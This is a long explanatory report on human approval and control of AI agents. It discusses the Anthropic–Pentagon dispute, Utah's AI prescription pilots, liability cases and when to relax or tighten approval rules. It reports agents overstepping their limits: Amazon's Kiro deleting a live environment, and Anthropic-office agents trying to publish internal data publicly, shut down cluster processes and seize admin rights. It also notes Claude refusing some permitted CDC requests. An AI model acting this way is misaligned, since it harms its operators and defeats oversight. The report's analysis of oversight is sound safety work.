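Technical standards for agents' permissions and credentials are incomplete. IMDA notes that current systems usually grant fixed permissions to one individual and have difficulty handling agents that serve several people with different permissions or create further agents. Developers are adding established login standards to the protocols that connect agents with tools, but two companies may still lack a common way to check each other's credentials, so Alder might have to phone the buyer.

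### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict by contract what a customer does with its product. Such restrictions led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026.

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means. The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

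The main events, from Lin's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gives up most of its restrictions but keeps these two |
| 9 January 2026 | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services |
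| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he may declare it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces the designation and bars military contractors from any business with the company |
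| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next day, the Pentagon's negotiator emails Amodei that the two sides are "very close" |
| 9 March | Anthropic challenges the designation in courts in California and Washington, because Hegseth relied on two different laws |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court declines to suspend the designation while it considers the case |
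| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims in California |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the designation under the other law |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The ruling struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim two to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, and the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its contracts. Anthropic argues that the appeals decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

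By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether Anthropic could interfere with an operation

The two courts emphasised different things about Anthropic's control over Claude. A Pentagon memo had warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a deployed model, and that the government had largely dropped the claim. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining objection was that it didn't trust the company.

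Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three judges at the appeals hearing in May suggested that AI's unpredictability and that lack of trust could together justify the decision. Their later majority opinion took seriously Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained" models could shut down unexpectedly and make operations fail.

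Both concerns can be partly right. A developer with no access to a model can't stop it remotely, but may have trained it to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial version instead of the government one. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, which should reveal many such refusals, though no test covers every situation.

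The Pentagon also accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said the accusation referred to a December 2025 meeting, where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic said it had never believed a private company should take part in operational decisions.

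However, an exception procedure changes the supplier's role. If officers can phone the supplier for an exception to a banned use, someone at the company has to judge a military operation, perhaps within minutes and without seeing the intelligence. A ban with no exceptions is stricter, but the supplier makes only one decision, when it signs the contract, and stays out of individual operations.

### Who should set such limits

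The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it wouldn't let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions (Common Dreams). Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that he also said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By the Pentagon's account, limits on these uses would forbid nothing it wanted to do, but accepting them would give a company a say over the military.

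Even if the Pentagon doesn't want to do these things, it may still have reason to object to the limits. People can disagree about what counts as "mass" surveillance or "human involvement", and a commander wouldn't want a contract dispute over those words during a war. "Lawful" is also broader than it may sound, since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the two limits on different grounds. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said today's AI systems aren't reliable enough to power them. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said the law hadn't caught up with the technology. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without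 a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of each person's life.

Anthropic's argument about weapons has more weight as expert advice than its argument about surveillance, because the company knows a lot about how its model fails but has no similar expertise on how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Even someone who thinks the military should make the final decision on weapons has reason to listen. Anthropic's position on surveillance rests more on a seller's freedom to refuse a sale. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch, and Lin agreed that the department may pick its own vendors. The legal dispute was about penalties that went beyond losing a customer.

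A supplier's limit covers only its own product, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised these concerns. A statute would apply to any model the military bought. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* therefore calls for limits in the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Congress is the better place to settle the surveillance question in particular, because voters can remove legislators but not a company's executives. But until Congress acts, a contract may contain the only written limit on a use that existing law permits.

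### Why organisations' rules differ

Competition encourages companies to require fewer approvals. If a supplier's discount ends at noon and the manager who must approve the purchase is in a meeting until two, a rival whose agent can buy without approval gets the better price. Governments face similar pressure. In a January memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". That may be right for software that sorts supply requests, but it is much harder to defend for weapons, where a mistake can kill people.

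Small firms may not have enough people for the usual controls. If different employees must add suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, a firm needs at least three people, and more to cover holidays. A two-person plumbing business can still ask its bank to hold payments to new accounts until both owners approve them, or pay an outside bookkeeper to phone suppliers. These measures cost less than hiring a reviewer, but they cover only the riskiest actions.

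National laws differ too. In the EU, a company that refuses loans automatically may need one of the exceptions in Article 22, while in Britain it can often go ahead if it provides safeguards. In China, official policy calls for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. A company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest, so the differences mostly affect its costs. The laws are more likely to conflict over records, because data protection law may restrict sending reviewers in another country the files they need to make a proper decision.

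Without standards, each organisation has to write its own tests. Congress has told the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing its AI models, but Basumallik and colleagues note that it isn't due until June 2027. The department then has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, and the definition of "major" excludes those with fewer than 500 users a year. A small team could therefore use a very powerful system that this requirement doesn't cover.

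Surveys suggest that many organisations lack rules for agents or don't follow the ones they have. The security company SailPoint surveyed 353 IT professionals for *AI agents: The new attack surface* (2025). 44% said their organisation had policies for securing AI agents, and 80% said their agents had taken unintended actions. SailPoint sells products for controlling agents' access, so it benefits from alarming results. An "unintended action" could also be trivial.

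Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. Most of these cases probably involved chatbots, such as pasting company data into a public one, and people may underreport their own rule-breaking. Neither survey measured how often agents acted without an approval their company required. An auditor could measure this by comparing agents' tool calls with approval records, but no public audit appears to have done this across a large group of companies.

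### The moral crumple zone

Suppose the finance manager approves the $80,000 payment and the money goes to a thief. The record shows the manager's name beside the word "approved", so the manager is the easiest person to blame.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame even when the operator had little control, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

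One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but "pilot error" is an incomplete explanation because the autopilot normally flew the plane at high altitude, so they had little practice at doing it by hand.

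A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also found that Uber supervised its drivers poorly and did too little about the complacency that automation causes. The company had earlier cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez failed in her duty to watch the road, but Uber decided how drivers worked, and a different driver alone in the car for hours might also have stopped paying attention.

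The usual reply to Elish is that someone has to be responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that nobody seems to be responsible for it. An $80,000 mistake could involve the model developer, the provider, the bank and three departments of the company, and each could blame another. If one person is named as responsible, that person has a reason to check carefully, and the people harmed know whom to ask for an explanation.

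A company can name people without creating a crumple zone if it makes each one responsible for what they controlled. If the manager had time to phone Alder and didn't, the manager should answer for that. If the company sent the manager 70 requests a day, the finance director who set that workload should answer for it. If the request displayed the wrong account number, the provider is at fault. IMDA reports that PwC Singapore divides responsibility in roughly this way for an agent that drafts internal reports. Reviewers check the drafts, a separate team builds and monitors the system, and a "use case owner" is accountable for ensuring proper human oversight.

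British financial regulators can penalise named executives as well as firms. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many were locked out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main IT supplier properly. Unlike call centre staff, Abarca had the authority to demand better evidence from the supplier.

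### Who pays when an approved action does harm

A deployer usually can't avoid liability by arguing that its AI system acted on its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

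Agents can also commit their companies to contracts that nobody reviewed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew about it. If the invoice agent tells a supplier "yes, please go ahead", the company may be bound even if nobody there approved it.

A contract made by software can be binding even when the price is far from the market rate. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on Quoine's platform. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were a mistake. The majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew when writing it and found no attempt to exploit a mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for cancelling them. Requiring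 human approval for trades far from the market rate might have prevented the problem.

If the manager approves an $80,000 payment to a fraudster's account, the company will probably bear most of the loss. It generally can't recover the money from its own bank if the order passed reasonable security checks, and suing the fraudster's bank is difficult. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a company sent about $559,000 to a fraudster after receiving a fake email about a supplier's new account. A federal appeals court ruled that the receiving credit union wasn't liable for depositing the money in an account that didn't match the supplier's name, because it didn't actually know about the mismatch.

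The company may still owe Alder $80,000 for the paper. American courts have sometimes asked which business could more easily have prevented the fraud, so Alder might bear the loss if the thief broke into its poorly protected email. Otherwise, the company pays twice and can recover at most $12,000 from the agent's provider under the contract in the earlier example. The provider will also point out that a manager approved the payment. An approval step can therefore strengthen the provider's defence, even if the approval request it designed was confusing.

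Human approval doesn't always protect a provider, though. In 2019 a Tesla driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. This division of responsibility is closer to Elish's view than the outcome in Tempe was.

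Courts may also look at which decisions a customer has handed over to a vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him at many companies. In 2024 the court allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that the employers had made Workday their agent by delegating some of the work of rejecting candidates to it. The court didn't decide whether the software discriminated.

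The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and a contract can't remove that right. The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover business losses such as the company's $80,000, so businesses still have to agree in their contracts who bears them.

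## How rules are relaxed and tightened

The invoice agent has made 1,000 payments in its first year without a known mistake. The finance manager, who approves everything above $5,000, asks to raise the limit to $10,000. The finance director has to decide whether that record is enough evidence, and how much weight to give the manager's request, since a higher limit would spare the manager tedious work.

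A fixed rule would spare the director this decision. Staff would know the limit, and nobody could push to raise it in a busy week. But a limit set when the agent was new may no longer suit it, because the agent has improved or fraudsters have learned to stay under $5,000. It makes sense to fix the rules for actions where one mistake could be very costly and waiting does little harm, such as changing bank details, and to adjust the others based on evidence.

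The manager can propose a higher limit but shouldn't set it alone, and the agent should have no access to the setting. More people can be allowed to tighten a rule temporarily, just as any clerk may stop the agent. Tightening a rule permanently needs the director's approval too, because extra requests can cause approval fatigue.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year trial of an AI system from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The company offers it to adults whose acne isn't severe. The system chooses among preapproved topical treatments based on photographs of the face and answers to medical questions. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

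Doctors' involvement decreases in three stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describe a different schedule from the one in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

| Stage | Press accounts | State office's account |
|---|---|---|
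| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes alone, and a physician reviews its decisions daily, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review decisions weekly |
| 3 | A physician checks a weekly sample | Physicians check at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |

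The office is describing its general model for such pilots, which may explain some of the differences. It lets a pilot leave the first stage only if the AI and the physicians agree in at least 95% of cases and the system has not missed any "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, "across hundreds of cases". The first 100 patients could supply that many cases only if each needed several prescriptions.

A condition like this is better than a patient count alone, because a company can reach its hundredth patient with a poor system. Nolla reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, so the company may expect to meet the condition easily.

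### What 100 clean cases can show

Even if the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the system may still make errors, since a system that is wrong once in 200 cases will often get through 100 without a mistake.

If the system makes an error with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

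(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 cases with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. If the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no errors in that many cases would be less than one in twenty.

The finance director can use the same calculation to judge the manager's request. With the attentive clerk and $5 review from the earlier threshold formula, a $10,000 limit makes sense if the agent gets fewer than about one payment in 1,800 wrong. Showing that would take about 5,400 clean payments. The agent's 1,000 clean payments only support an upper bound of 0.3%, or one in 333, on its error rate, so the request is premature.

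Utah's 95% condition is also looser than requiring no disagreements. The AI passes if physicians disagree with it in 5 of 100 cases, although the true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 10%. Many disagreements will be harmless, such as a preference for one cream over another, so the office needs to know how serious they were as well as how many occurred.

### Why the real error rate may be higher

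The calculation includes only errors that someone notices. If the physician catches half of them, the upper limit doubles, to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. The general formula is 3 ÷ (n × d), where n is the number of cases and d is the share of errors caught. The two independent approvals in the state's version should help, provided the second physician doesn't see the first one's answer.

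How the office counts agreement also matters. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to a commentary quoted by Human Progress, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of those recommendations. If the physicians judged independently, each could have disagreed with 17% of the recommendations and the figure would still be 97%, because both would disagree with only about 3%. Requiring both physicians to agree would be a much stricter test.

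Rare, severe errors are the hardest to rule out. If the acne system seriously harmed one patient in 2,000, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious harm in the first 500 patients. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases with no serious harm. A pilot of this size can't show that, so it relies mainly on the short list of mild treatments and the exclusions to protect patients from severe harm. Extending the system to isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects, would need much more evidence than a good record with creams.

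The mix of patients may also change. Software that reads photographs of skin has often performed worse on darker skin. If only ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin, ten clean results leave an upper limit of 26% for that group (the 3 ÷ n shortcut is too rough for so few patients). If advertising later brings in many more patients with dark skin, the overall 3% limit would be a poor guide to their risk.

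Utah tightened the rule for advancing its Doctronic pilot, which *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* says covers 192 drugs. At first, the company could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of just over one per drug. Utah now requires 250 within each group of medications before that group can advance. If none of those 250 has an error, the upper limit on the group's error rate is 1.2%. Under the old rule, a group could have advanced with only 20 prescriptions, and even with no errors its upper limit would have been 14%.

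An update to the model weakens the evidence in a different way, because the 500 clean cases came from the old version. Restarting the count after each update would be safest, but a company that updates every month might never leave the first stage. A reasonable compromise is to run the old cases through the new version and have physicians review those where the answer changes. If 480 of the 500 answers are identical, physicians have 20 cases to review. This works less well if the new version asks patients different questions, since nobody knows how the old patients would have answered them.

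### Who can change Utah's rules

The AI office can't approve a pilot unless the agency that regulates the profession agrees. For prescriptions, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The office has mixed aims, since its published objectives include both protecting the public and fostering innovation.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board advises on these agreements but doesn't sign them. In an April 2026 letter, the board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. It urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement was "a controlled test" and that the state had no stake in any company's success.

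The pilot continued, but the board gained some influence over later ones. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals, and Nolla consulted the board before launching. Giving the board a veto would protect patients from an office that was too keen on a new product. But it would also let the board, whose members are mostly physicians, block competition with physicians, so there is a case for allowing vetoes only on safety grounds and requiring the board to give reasons.

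The terms for changing a pilot have shifted slightly in the companies' favour. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, allowed the office's director to amend the safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division. The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires all parties to sign an amendment, so Nolla can refuse a stricter protocol. The office could then end the pilot, since it may end any agreement at any time and for any reason, but that would be a heavy response to a modest problem.

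The state can relax only its own rules. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### Anthropic's change of default

A company can extend relaxed approval rules to far more people without asking a regulator. Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code's automated review, as an optional preview for Team customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

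Anthropic made the decision itself. Its safety evidence was the research covered earlier, including the test in which the automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. It also had commercial reasons. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the keenest developers adopted it first.

That evidence is reasonably strong for coding, but Anthropic notes that the data cover only Claude Code. Someone who uses another Claude app to answer email or book travel faces different risks, and people reviewed everyday actions in Yan's experiment much better than they reviewed commands in Anthropic's. The case for replacing human approval is therefore weaker outside coding, unless the automated reviewer does equally well there.

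Customers could opt out of the change. Users can switch modes, and anyone who had already set a default kept it, though some saw a prompt suggesting auto mode. Administrators can choose a default for their whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Enterprise customers and customers who use Claude through cloud providers had to opt in at first, and Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

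These choices protect customers who follow such announcements, but many others will keep the default setting. People affected by a customer's agent, such as those whose data it handles, have no say. Utah's patients have more say, because they consent to the service and can ask for a human doctor at any time.

The two relaxations also differ in how they could end. The Utah pilot stops on 5 October 2027 unless the state extends it. Anthropic's announcement includes no end date and no failure rate at which human approval would become the default again. Auto mode does go back to asking the user after repeated blocks, but only for that session. Anthropic could quickly reverse the default with a software update if it chose to.

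### When to tighten a rule

A company that waits for a serious loss before tightening its rules will often be too late. It can choose earlier triggers in advance, while nobody is under pressure to explain them away:

| Trigger | Response for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong account | A person approves every payment until someone finds the cause |
| A bank rejects a payment because the name doesn't match | Staff investigate as if the money had gone, and approve similar payments meanwhile |
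| The provider replaces the model | Staff rerun old invoices and review those with different results |
| The agent gets a new tool | A person approves each use at first |
| Reviewers refuse fewer payments than before | The company plants test payments before it changes any limit |

Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and do less harm. Anthropic describes three from its own offices, all of which the automated reviewer stopped. One agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training runs in progress. A third, asked for read-only access to billing, tried to get full administrative control. These cases show what agents will attempt, and the automated reviewer misses some dangerous actions, so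 they are a good reason to add fixed limits on publishing, mass shutdowns and administrator rights.

New tools need their own review, even if the agent has used its old ones perfectly. If the invoice agent gains a tool for creating suppliers, its clean record doesn't show how it will combine that tool with its ability to make payments.

If reviewers used to refuse 4% of an agent's payments and now refuse 1%, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the requests. Only an improvement in the agent would justify a higher limit, so the company should plant errors in some requests and check whether reviewers catch them.

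When people check only a sample of an agent's actions, they notice changes in its behaviour more slowly. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a month, an update causes it to get 1% of them wrong, and a clerk checks 100. Even if the clerk would recognise every wrong payment, there is a 37% chance that the month's sample contains none. The company should check a larger sample for a while after an update.

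### Amazon's extra approval

In December 2025 a tool that Amazon Web Services customers use to examine their cloud costs failed in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and that it had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they didn't.

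Amazon publicly disputed this account. It confirmed a brief interruption but attributed it to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool. It also said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Both explanations can be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action that a person has given it the power to carry out. Amazon doesn't accept that AI caused the failure, but its reply is good evidence that it added a human check afterwards. The check may be narrower than it sounds, because a colleague who approves an engineer's access to a live system won't necessarily see the command the engineer's agent later runs there.

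### Is it harder to go back?

Rules are probably easier to relax than to tighten again. Each month without an accident seems to support loosening a rule, and the time saved is visible immediately. After a company relaxes a rule, it moves the reviewers to other work and customers get used to fast service. Bringing approval back then obviously takes staff time and slows service, but nobody can point to the accidents it prevents.

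The cases from 2026 only partly support this worry. Amazon added a check within about two months of its outage, though it controlled both the system and the rule. The Utah office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months into the state's first pilot, physicians still had to authorise every renewal, even though nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats.

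Other changes loosened the rules. The signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in Doctronic's second phase, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes that phase as a check of 10% of cases. If physicians review 100 cases instead of 1,000 and find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. Such a change attracts much less attention than a pilot's launch, but it removes most of the evidence the phase was meant to produce.

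An expiry date helps because the stricter rule returns if nobody acts. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) limits an agreement to 12 months and requires a company that wants an extension to request it at least 30 days before the end. However, extensions can become routine. Doctronic's agreement allowed one, while the act as amended in 2026 allows two, so a pilot can now last three years. An expiry date also doesn't address failures that happen early in a pilot.

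Independent reviewers can act on problems that nobody listed in advance, such as a slow rise in minor complaints. In Utah, outside auditors examine records of the AI's decisions, with patients' identities removed. But a reviewer who can only advise may have little effect, as the medical board found in April. A reviewer paid by the company may also hesitate to recommend closing the service.

Automatic return is the fastest of the three because nobody has to argue for it first. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's rules for pilots like Nolla's, a company must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report pauses autonomous prescribing and puts physicians back in charge of every case. This gives the company a reason to describe a severe event as moderate, so someone outside the company should judge how severe an event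 is, using complaints from patients and pharmacists as well as the company's reports.

The return to full review also works only if enough reviewers are available. Suppose the acne system issues 200 prescriptions a day and physicians check 10% of them at three minutes each, which takes one hour. If two physicians must each approve every prescription, they need 20 hours between them. A company that hasn't kept more physicians on call must either make patients wait or hurry the reviews, and hurried reviews would protect patients much less.

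The finance director could combine these methods when the agent eventually has enough clean payments to justify a higher limit:

> Until 30 June, the agent may pay matched invoices of up to $10,000 without approval. The limit returns to $5,000 on 1 July unless the finance director renews the higher limit after reading an audit by someone outside the accounts department. It returns to $5,000 immediately if the agent pays the wrong account or the provider replaces the model, and only the finance director may raise it again.

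The software should carry out both returns automatically. Otherwise, the higher limit will still apply on 1 July if the person responsible for changing the setting is on holiday.
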